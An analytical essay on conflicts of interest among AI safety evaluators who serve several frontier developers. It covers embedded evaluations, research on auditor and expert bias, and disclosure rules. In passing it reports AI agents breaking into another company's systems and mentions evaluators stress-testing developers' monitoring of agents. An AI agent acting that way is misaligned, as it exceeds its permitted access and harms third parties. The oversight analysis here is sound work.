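# Independence of evaluation and safety staff who serve more than one organisation

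## People who serve several organisations, and what independence means

A developer is a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests those models or examines the developer's safety practices. Many evaluators work with several competing developers, either at the same time or one after another. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a well-documented example. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). That summer, METR sent a researcher to do much the same work for three weeks inside OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August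 risk report, and by mid-November it had agreed to do further work at OpenAI.

Nothing in that sequence is improper, but it puts METR's researchers in an awkward position. They need the goodwill of both companies to get access again, and they can't help carrying what they learned at one company into their work at the other. Anyone who reads METR's findings about either company has to trust that none of this affected the findings. A tie or incentive like this, which could pull a person's judgement away from the duty they owe, is a conflict of interest. The conflict exists as soon as the tie or incentive does, even if the person goes on to judge perfectly well.

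### Forms of overlap

An evaluator can serve several developers at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents at work inside frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and the assessment window for all four was 16 February to 16 March.

A firm can also evaluate a developer while doing business with it. Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, is to examine Anthropic from the inside, while Accenture has a separate partnership to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

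Some people hold two posts. OpenAI has a nonprofit board and a separate board for its commercial arm. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit board in September 2026 and also attends the commercial one as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government on technology, which makes him an example of a public adviser with an outside post. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano worked on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021, so he has also moved from its staff to its board.

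Affiliated companies may share a safety team, in which case the same people check a model for the company that trains it and for the sister company that sells it. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, but with a committee instead of a team. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he would join its Safety and Security Committee as a director of the nonprofit. The committee oversees risk management at OpenAI, where the commercial arm produces the models.

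A person can also work for two evaluators while examining a single developer, an overlap that is easy to miss. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outsiders went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two of them were METR staff, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was an employee of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, under contract to METR. This arrangement does no obvious harm, but it affects how much reassurance a reader should take from seeing two organisations' names on an investigation, since there was only one team.

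### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have faced questions about their independence for much longer than AI evaluators have, and they distinguish two kinds. Independence in fact means reaching a conclusion on the evidence, unaffected by any tie to the party assessed. Independence in appearance means having no tie that would lead an informed outsider to doubt the conclusion. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants requires both of auditors, though it calls the first "independence of mind".

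Independence in fact and independence in appearance can each exist without the other. An evaluator with an old friend at OpenAI may write a scrupulous report about OpenAI, while one with no ties to any developer may still slant a finding, perhaps because alarming results please donors. Independence in fact is a state of mind, which outsiders cannot inspect, but they can list a person's ties. Practical rules therefore mostly deal with appearance, and as a result they sometimes exclude people who would have judged well and admit people who will not.

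Published criticism of a host is some evidence that an evaluator is independent in fact. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood reported several faults in OpenAI's internal monitoring after their summer visit. A wholly captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that. But the public got only a broad summary of a longer internal report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the summary changed the emphasis.

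*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence specifically for AI evaluation. Under its definition, evaluators must be able to use their own judgement over methods and interpretation, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure for the tests. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have the institutional footing to keep going over time. An evaluator that is free to publish anything could still fail to meet this definition because the computing power it relies on may not be available next year.

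Adan and colleagues count resources as the evaluator's own only if no provider can withdraw them at its discretion, so a philanthropic grant counts in full and a provider's free credits only in part. They give more weight to supplies than the accountants do, and for frontier models the supplier is often the developer itself. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations but has received access and tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By that test, it has only partial control over the resources it uses. Adan and colleagues drew their rule from African evaluation projects and from joint tests by government institutes, where the gap in resources is much wider, but the same reasoning applies to METR because developers can withdraw the access and tokens they provide.

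### Five threats to independence

The accountants' code groups the ways a tie can damage judgement into five threats. The list was written for company accounts, but it also fits AI evaluation well.

*Self-interest* is the plainest threat to independence. A financial or other stake could sway the judgement, as when a firm that evaluates a developer also sells jointly with it and could lose that business over a harsh report. Access can also be a stake. METR disclosed, as NPR reported, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it a reason to keep relations cordial. A possible sale of the whole evaluator is a larger stake. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of the firms OpenAI chose as assessors in November 2026. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI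 had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator that has had such an approach still knows how much a good relationship with the developer might be worth.

*Self-review* arises when people have to judge work that they did or advised on. A director who sits on the two related boards faces it after approving a safety plan at the company and then scrutinising it from the nonprofit. A shared safety team faces it if it designs a safeguard for one affiliate and certifies it for another. Outside evaluators drift into self-review more slowly. OpenAI said that the findings of METR and Redwood helped it strengthen its safeguards, and it has since agreed in outline with METR on a second, broader assessment of its monitoring. METR would then be examining a system that its criticism had helped to shape. The threat is mild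 at this stage, because finding a fault is not the same as designing the repair, but it grows with every round of assessment.

An *advocacy* threat exists when someone promotes an organisation's position so far that their objectivity suffers. For example, officials may ask a public adviser who also sits on a developer's board whether a proposed rule is workable, when the developer has its own view on the answer. The adviser may give an honest opinion that happens to match the company's, but the officials will be unable to tell it from advocacy. A consulting firm has a similar problem when it assesses a developer whose products it recommends to its own clients.

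*Familiarity* means that a long or close relationship has made the evaluator too sympathetic, or too ready to accept what the other side tells them. People who leave a developer to evaluate it bring familiarity with them, because they are assessing former colleagues. It can also develop without a job change. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI developers, and that some of the people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Working inside a developer for weeks or months also increases familiarity.

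The last is *intimidation*, where real or perceived pressure deters a person from judging objectively. An evaluator that works with several frontier developers is probably less protected from it than an accounting firm with hundreds of clients, because there are only a handful of these developers and they grant access largely as they see fit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He was talking about the terms on which evaluators get access, and he gave no instance of a developer punishing one for an unwelcome finding. But evaluators may feel pressure even if no developer punishes or threatens them. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure and feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future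 access.

The matches are approximate, and most forms of overlap pose more than one threat. Under the code, an accountant who finds a threat should judge how serious it is, and then end the tie, add a safeguard or turn the work down.

### Embedded evaluation and its rise in 2026

Most outside evaluators of frontier AI have tested models shortly before release by sending them questions and tasks through an external interface. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's own offices. It compares the level of access with that of employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers (who study whether a model pursues what its makers intend). The argument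 for embedding evaluators is that some risks depend on how a developer uses its models internally, including what permissions the agents have, who watches them and what happens when an alarm goes off, and a tester using an external interface sees little of this. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production already work on site.

Charnock and colleagues count METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks on a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the pilot showed such visits to be feasible and valuable. Their conclusion about feasibility seems fair, but one person's review of part of one developer's controls cannot show much about how a standing arrangement would work, let alone how an evaluator would handle standing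 arrangements with two rivals.

In the summer, the three-person team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR published the team's account on 26 August. METR and Redwood also each placed a researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to stress-test its monitoring. They did not describe this exercise publicly until 22 October.

The pledges followed in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised them employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. In mid-September Anthropic named Accenture as its partner. NPR called this the first embedded partnership in the field, which is correct if one excludes the earlier trial visits.

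On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. One of its voluntary commitments is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. That wording does not specify how much the auditor gets to see.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics replied, in articles such as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026),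 that the access falls short of what Altman had promised two months earlier.

Working for several developers matters more when evaluators are embedded than when they work from outside. A remote tester mainly sees a model's answers. An embedded one also picks up what Charnock and colleagues call tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers approach security problems or where they think their own systems are weak, and may overhear things unrelated to the assignment. A developer can keep a laptop on its premises, but it can't control what a researcher remembers when they go to work at another developer's office.

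### Why overlap is common

Very few evaluators are without ties, which limits the simplest remedy of using only those. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted legislation for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Presumably even fewer can carry out an embedded evaluation. Charnock and colleagues expect that, to do this work, those few will have to take staff off other tasks, such as testing models before release.

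Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it have probably dealt with the companies at some point in their careers. He has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. People learn to test frontier models largely by working with them, and the developers own those models, so the experience that qualifies an evaluator tends to create a tie to the developers.

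A shortage of staff seems to be a bigger constraint than money, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Yet the team it sent to OpenAI that summer, for one of the most closely watched AI incidents of the year, had two of its own people and one borrowed from Redwood.

Meanwhile, demand for evaluators is growing. Besides the pledges and the accord, Illinois now has a law, SB 315, which according to Charnock and colleagues requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with it. More developers will be hiring from the same small pool of evaluators for some time.

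Developers have begun to resist sharing evaluators. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 to stop leaks of trade secrets included barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The effect of such a ban depends largely on whether it binds individual researchers or the organisations that employ them. Little is lost if it binds only individuals, because METR can send one researcher to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. If it binds organisations, a developer that engages a capable evaluator makes it unavailable to all the others until the engagement ends.

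## How divided service affects judgement

A rule against working for rival developers would disqualify many evaluators, so it matters how much such ties change their conclusions. An evaluator may knowingly soften a harsh finding because reporting it would hurt their own interests. A tie may also bias what the evaluator believes, so that they honestly report a skewed conclusion. Anyone who sets up an evaluation needs to consider both effects, because rewards and penalties are likely to work better against deliberate softening than against sincere bias.

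### Repeat work and access

Hope of repeat work is the simplest mechanism. Suppose a factory must file a pollution report every year and can choose the auditor who writes it. If the auditor reports a violation, the factory gets into trouble with the regulator and can hire somebody else next year, so an auditor who reports that all is well is more likely to keep the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied a market of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat and add that a reputation for leniency also attracts other factories. Over time, lenient auditors would take business from strict ones, so the market as a whole could become lenient even if no auditor changed their standards.

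That further step matters for anyone who serves several organisations. The few frontier developers can all read what METR publishes about any one of them. A developer might enjoy a harsh report on its rival, but it would also learn what to expect if it let METR in. Having several clients may therefore not make an evaluator more independent, even if it could survive losing any one of them.

Fear of losing access works in much the same way, even when no money changes hands. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer either volunteers for one or commissions and pays for one. In both cases, the developer largely decides who the evaluators are, what they assess and what becomes public. An evaluator that refuses payment, as METR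 does, removes the financial pressure but still faces pressure to keep its access.

Anxiety about being invited back may affect an evaluator's judgement long before anyone writes a finding. The evaluator might propose a narrower review, accept too short a deadline, or put off an awkward question until the next visit, and could still produce a report in which every sentence is accurate.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

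Duflo and colleagues could measure how these incentives affect reports because a second person can measure a plant's true pollution level independently. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

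The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233, which they had picked at random, to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
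- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for suspended particles, an important air pollutant. Back-checks at the same group of plants found 59% over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

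The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. In response, the plants reduced their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The researchers presume that the plants did this because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports.

Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of the 34 in the second, worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each of these firms' reports under the two systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so honest firms joining that system cannot explain the improvement. A stricter test, which compared each firm's readings with the back-checks, gave a result in the same direction, but it covered far fewer readings and the result was not statistically significant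 at the usual threshold.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise it separately.

AI evaluators face much the same incentive as the Gujarat auditors, since developers choose their evaluators and can decline to rehire them. The effect is probably smaller in AI, because many Gujarat auditors were selling a cheap report that the regulator barely reviewed, while METR publishes under its own name to readers eager to find fault with its work. I expect AI evaluators to adjust their emphasis in the developer's favour far more often than they invent results.

 

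The remedy would also be harder to copy for AI evaluation. An engineer can measure the smoke from a boiler again ten days later, but a developer may have changed how it monitors its agents by then, and two competent people can disagree about whether the monitoring was adequate. Back-checks could work for narrower questions, such as whether a particular attack gets past a particular monitor, if the developer preserves the version the first evaluator tested. A central fund could pay AI evaluators too, but those who need access more than money would still depend on the developer.

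### Loyalty to the side that engaged the expert

Experts can lean towards a client even when the other side pays the same. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested this on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who often assess offenders for one side in a court case. The researchers offered them free training in two standard instruments: the PCL-R, a clinician's rating of psychopathic traits, and the Static-99, a more standardised score for the risk that a sexual offender will reoffend. In exchange, the experts agreed to score case files for what they believed was a real legal matter.

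Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 108 of the 118 experts who signed up came back three weeks later to score files at $100 each. A retired lawyer falsely told half of them that he was with the prosecution and the other half that he was with the defence, talked to them for about 15 minutes, and left. All the experts then scored the same three main cases. Only four guessed that the exercise was staged.

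Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. On the PCL-R, the average gap was about three points in each main case. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert favoured their own side. Pacific Standard reports that the differences were not related to the experts' experience, specialism or attitudes to sex offenders.

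Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, list three processes that could produce this loyalty. The expert may come to feel part of a team, may unconsciously give more weight to evidence that suits the team, and may depend on it for income. Critics of embedded evaluation worry about the first of these, sympathy with colleagues. If 15 minutes with a lawyer can shift scores, three weeks in a developer's office could plausibly have a larger effect.

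An evaluator that serves two rivals, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, may be no less biased than one that serves a single developer. The experts in this experiment leaned towards whoever had engaged them for the task in hand, so loyalties to two developers might not cancel out. An evaluator could likewise be a little too lenient with each developer in turn. Its comparison of the two might then be fair even though both reports were too favourable.

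The gaps are larger in real court cases than in the experiment. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes proceedings in which prosecution experts gave average PCL-R scores of around 24, while defence experts gave the same offenders around 18. Some of the difference may arise because lawyers can pick experts who already favour their side and experts can pick their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists who they would work for in death penalty cases. Most (68%) would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The 9% opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone.

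AI evaluation probably has a similar selection effect. A researcher who believes that nobody should be building frontier models is unlikely to want a position at OpenAI, and OpenAI is unlikely to offer one. The people who take these positions may be fair, but their views may not be typical of the field.

Loyalty also has more room to influence judgement when a question is less clear-cut. In the experiment, the effect was weaker on the more standardised Static-99 than on the PCL-R. Research summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that experts are more prone to take sides when the evidence is not blatantly flawed, which leaves more to interpretation. Whether an AI agent escaped from its test environment is usually fairly clear, but embedded evaluators spend a lot of their time on much less clear questions, such as whether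 a developer's monitoring is good enough.

Loyalty may also affect how experts present a result more than it affects the result itself. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that their score-reporting habits differed by the side they usually worked for. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the victim's side or the court had engaged them. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the victim's side did. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference.

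These findings suggest reading an AI evaluator's report for what it stresses and leaves out, as well as for its verdict. But they come from courtrooms, where two sides oppose each other. An evaluator working inside a developer has no opponent to beat, and many of the staff around them want to hear about faults. Loyalty to the developer might even encourage frank criticism in private and soften only what the public reads. Researchers could test this with a design like Murrie's, giving AI evaluators identical agent logs and telling half of them that the developer had engaged them and the other half that a government institute had.

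### Bias that people believe

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined people's public statements and their private judgements, including some for which they had clear incentives to be objective. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both. Because the two were consistent, the paper concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments. If they had only been pretending, they would presumably have given a straight answer in private or when they had an incentive to be accurate.

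One explanation is that self-interest works automatically, while applying a professional duty takes deliberate thought. By the time auditors ask what the rules require, they may already have a favourable impression of the client's figures, and they can't easily correct for an influence they haven't noticed. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for their theory of why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

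*(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) describes follow-up surveys in which the forensic experts, too, accepted that experts in general take sides but often did not see the risk in themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard that public-sector experts thought private practitioners would be the vulnerable ones. Even an honest evaluator's assurance that a tie had no effect on them is therefore weak evidence.

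Declaring the tie may not improve the evaluator's judgement, either. *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* (Jamal, Marshall and Tan, 2016) reports an experiment with experienced professional valuers. When the conflict pulled in the same direction as the current client's interests, disclosing it increased the bias in that client's favour. Readers still need to know about METR's ties, but listing them may not make METR's researchers more objective.

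This is in some tension with the results from Gujarat, where changing the incentives made auditors far more truthful. The most likely explanation is that much of the false reporting in Gujarat was deliberate. Auditors who have not taken a reading know that they are making up the number, and can stop when the incentives change. The new system also stopped plants from choosing and paying their auditors, which is a bigger change than rewarding accuracy while the affiliation stays in place. AI evaluators seem more likely to resemble the forensic experts than the Gujarat auditors, so removing or weakening a tie should improve their judgement more than a bonus for accuracy would.

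Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's result makes unconscious bias in AI evaluation plausible, but it does not show how large that bias is. A METR researcher has colleagues who check the work and a reputation that depends on it, and both may limit the bias.

### Reviewing one's own advice

People who judge their own earlier work have a reason to think well of it. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of how well three offender risk instruments, including the Static-99, predicted reoffending. The average correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.37 in studies by the instruments' own authors and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The gap remained significant without the studies that had introduced the instruments.

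People who design an instrument may use it more carefully than others do, so the better results in their own studies need not reflect bias. But a reader who saw only those studies would expect the instrument to perform better than it does when other people use it.

An AI evaluator that returns to a developer which followed its advice, as METR may at OpenAI, is in a similar position. The bias could also run the other way, since an evaluator whose advice was ignored might be quick to find that things had gone wrong. An evaluator that serves several developers and recommends the same safeguard to all of them has a motive to believe that it works at each one.

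### What shared evaluators contribute

The best argument for sharing evaluators is that it makes developers easier to compare. Murrie and Boccaccini report field studies which strongly suggest that experts differ in how they assess people, apart from any loyalty to a side. AI evaluators presumably differ too. If METR examined Anthropic, Apollo Research examined OpenAI, and one report was more worrying, a reader could not tell whether the developers or the evaluators accounted for the difference. Having METR examine both would remove much of that doubt. Duflo and colleagues used the same logic when they compared audit firms that worked under both systems.

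A comparison between companies is only as reliable as the match between what the evaluator saw at each. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system under particular conditions of use, not to a developer or a family of models in general. Assessing all the developers in the same period, as METR did with four in early 2026, helps with timing but does not correct for one company showing the evaluator more than another.

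Evaluators also learn at one developer what to look for at the next. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's pilot at Anthropic identified several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring of its agents. When METR did similar work at OpenAI a few months later, its staff were presumably better at spotting such weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues also expect evaluators to respond faster after an incident if they already know the developer's systems and have agreed their access in advance. The team that went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

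These are individual cases, and nobody ran a parallel review with an inexperienced team to see how much the experience helped. Developers will also accept only so much of this learning, because the details most useful at OpenAI are likely to be the ones Anthropic most wants to keep private.

Finally, sharing staff makes better use of scarce skill. Excluding everyone who has worked with another developer would mean finding replacements, and formal qualifications do not guarantee that the replacements can do the job. When Otzipka and Volbert recruited people with a background in credibility assessment, they turned away 78 who got at least one of two basic questions about it wrong. Some people with degrees in legal psychology lacked the necessary knowledge.

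The results from Gujarat are somewhat encouraging. The new system used auditors the regulator had already certified and let them keep serving several plants at once, even though around nine in ten of the plants were in textiles. False reporting still fell sharply. The trouble seems to have come mainly from how plants chose, paid and checked on their auditors, which the researchers could change without finding new auditors or giving each plant its own.

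### Shared blind spots

Sharing evaluators creates another problem, even when nobody feels any loyalty or pressure. People with the same training and tools tend to miss the same things, so a second review from them adds less than it appears to.

Suppose that each of two reviews misses a certain serious fault with probability *p*, and that *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, a miss by one review says nothing about whether the other will miss. If *r* is 1, they always miss or catch the fault together. The probability that both miss it is:

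*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated reviews both miss the fault. The second is the extra chance that comes from their errors going together. It equals the correlation multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single review that either misses or catches the fault. With *p* = 0.3, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both reviews miss the fault | Chance that the second review catches a fault the first missed |
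|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 35% |
| 1 (one team in effect reviews twice) | 0.3 | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss is more than twice what it would be if the reviews were unrelated. The joint investigation of the Hugging Face break-in belongs near the bottom row, because METR and Redwood supplied a single team. Two separate teams would do better, but how much better depends on how differently they work. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If two evaluators rely on the same model to read a developer's logs, they may well miss the same things.

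Experience can make up for some of this. Suppose a veteran team that has worked at several developers misses the fault only 20% of the time. Even if its second review adds nothing, it does about as well as two less experienced teams that each miss the fault 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.5, since the chance that both miss it is 19.5%. That chance would fall to 9% if the two newer teams' misses were independent. Whether to share evaluators therefore depends partly on how much evaluators learn by moving between developers and how similar the alternative teams are to one another, both of which are hard to observe.

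When several companies share an evaluator, a fault they have in common can be more likely to go entirely unnoticed. Suppose four developers have the same fault, and one evaluator examines all four and either recognises it everywhere or misses it everywhere. If the chance of a miss is 30%, the evaluator overlooks the fault at 1.2 developers on average, the same as four unrelated evaluators who each have a 30% chance of missing it. But the chance that nobody finds the fault is 30% with the shared evaluator and less than 1% with four unrelated ones (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). This matters a great deal if evaluators publish what they find, because one discovery could prompt all four developers to check their systems.

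A second reviewer can be useful without being as good as the first. If the first misses 30% of such faults and the second misses 40% for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss a given fault is 12%. That chance would be higher if the second reviewer also missed only 30% but had errors with a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. A developer or regulator that can afford one more evaluator may therefore do better to choose one with different methods than the most experienced one available.

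## Listing an evaluator's ties and deciding which disqualify

Anyone choosing an evaluator needs to list its ties and then decide which ones disqualify it. The list can be long, because evaluators give up only some time and privacy by answering questions. Disqualification takes scarce people off the work, so it needs a narrower test.

### Drawing up the list

The first step is to write down what the assessment covers: the developer, the systems or practices under review, and the developer's direct competitors. People cannot say whether they have a relevant tie until they know this.

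The questions should then go to everyone who can affect the findings, including people who will never enter the developer's offices. The evaluator's leaders approve the reports and choose which reviews to take on, and its board appoints the leaders. Board members can have several ties. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Dattani signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), as co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These posts may never cause a problem, but a questionnaire sent only to researchers would miss them.

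Large funders should say whether they own part of the developer or a competitor. Staff should declare their close family's ties as far as they know them. For shares, close family means a spouse or partner and any dependants, because their money is in practice the staff member's own. For jobs, it makes sense to add parents, siblings and adult children, but staff should not have to ask these relatives about their savings.

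A workable set of questions looks like this:

| Tie to the developer or a direct competitor | Who answers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and board seats | Staff, leaders and board, for themselves and close family | Now and the past four years |
| Consulting and paid advice | Staff, leaders and board | The past four years |
| Shares, options and promises of shares | Staff, leaders and board, for themselves, spouses and dependants; large funders | Now, including shares the holder cannot yet sell |
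| Job offers, applications and informal talks about a job | Staff and leaders | Now, and until the report is out |
| Grants, fees, free use of models and other business | The organisation | The past four years, and anything promised |
| Close friendships and relationships with people whose work is under review | Staff and leaders | Now |

The four-year limit comes from academic publishing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Any such limit is arbitrary, and it should not apply to people who helped to build or advise on the system under review. They should disclose their involvement however long ago it was, because they would be judging their own work.

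One round of questions about ties isn't enough for a long assignment. According to thezvi, Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months, which is long enough for one of them to get a job offer. Staff should report new ties within a few days, and everyone should confirm their answers before the report comes out.

### Who decides, and what to publish

People with a tie are poor judges of its effect on them, so they shouldn't decide whether it disqualifies them. The project leader shouldn't decide either, since losing a team member makes the leader's job harder. A compliance officer or a board member with no ties to the developer is a better choice. The developer should see the list of ties but have no veto, since it could use an old consulting job as an excuse to remove a critic. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the agreement between evaluator and developer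 cover independence and conflicts of interest. That agreement can settle this point before anyone has a particular person in mind.

METR has a useful test for deciding whether a tie disqualifies an evaluator. Under its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write out the full details of a possible conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of it. Writing out the details makes a tie harder to dismiss, but METR's own staff still have to imagine the outsider's reaction. For a serious tie, they could show the text to a real outsider.

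A tie can disqualify an evaluator from only part of the work. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to an evaluation team how OpenAI stores its agents' logs and leave the findings to others.

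The published report should give each remaining tie, what the person did on the assessment, and why the evaluator let them do it. It can leave out a spouse's name and give the value of shares as a range. It should also include the questions the evaluator asked about ties, because "no conflicts" means little if nobody asked about job offers.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it requires evaluators to disclose

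AI evaluators already have a common standard for some of this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025 (the date is from Transluce's *Governance*). The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and SecureBio, which tests whether models could help cause biological harm, says it co-developed the standard. Both assess developers' models, so the evaluators wrote the rules that readers are meant to judge them by. Professional standards often begin this way, but readers still have reason to look closely at where the rules are lenient.

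The firmest rule on ties is in Section 2.2: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the developer under assessment. The rule doesn't set a percentage of shares or income that counts as control, so people could disagree about whether a developer that owns, say, a fifth of an evaluator controls it.

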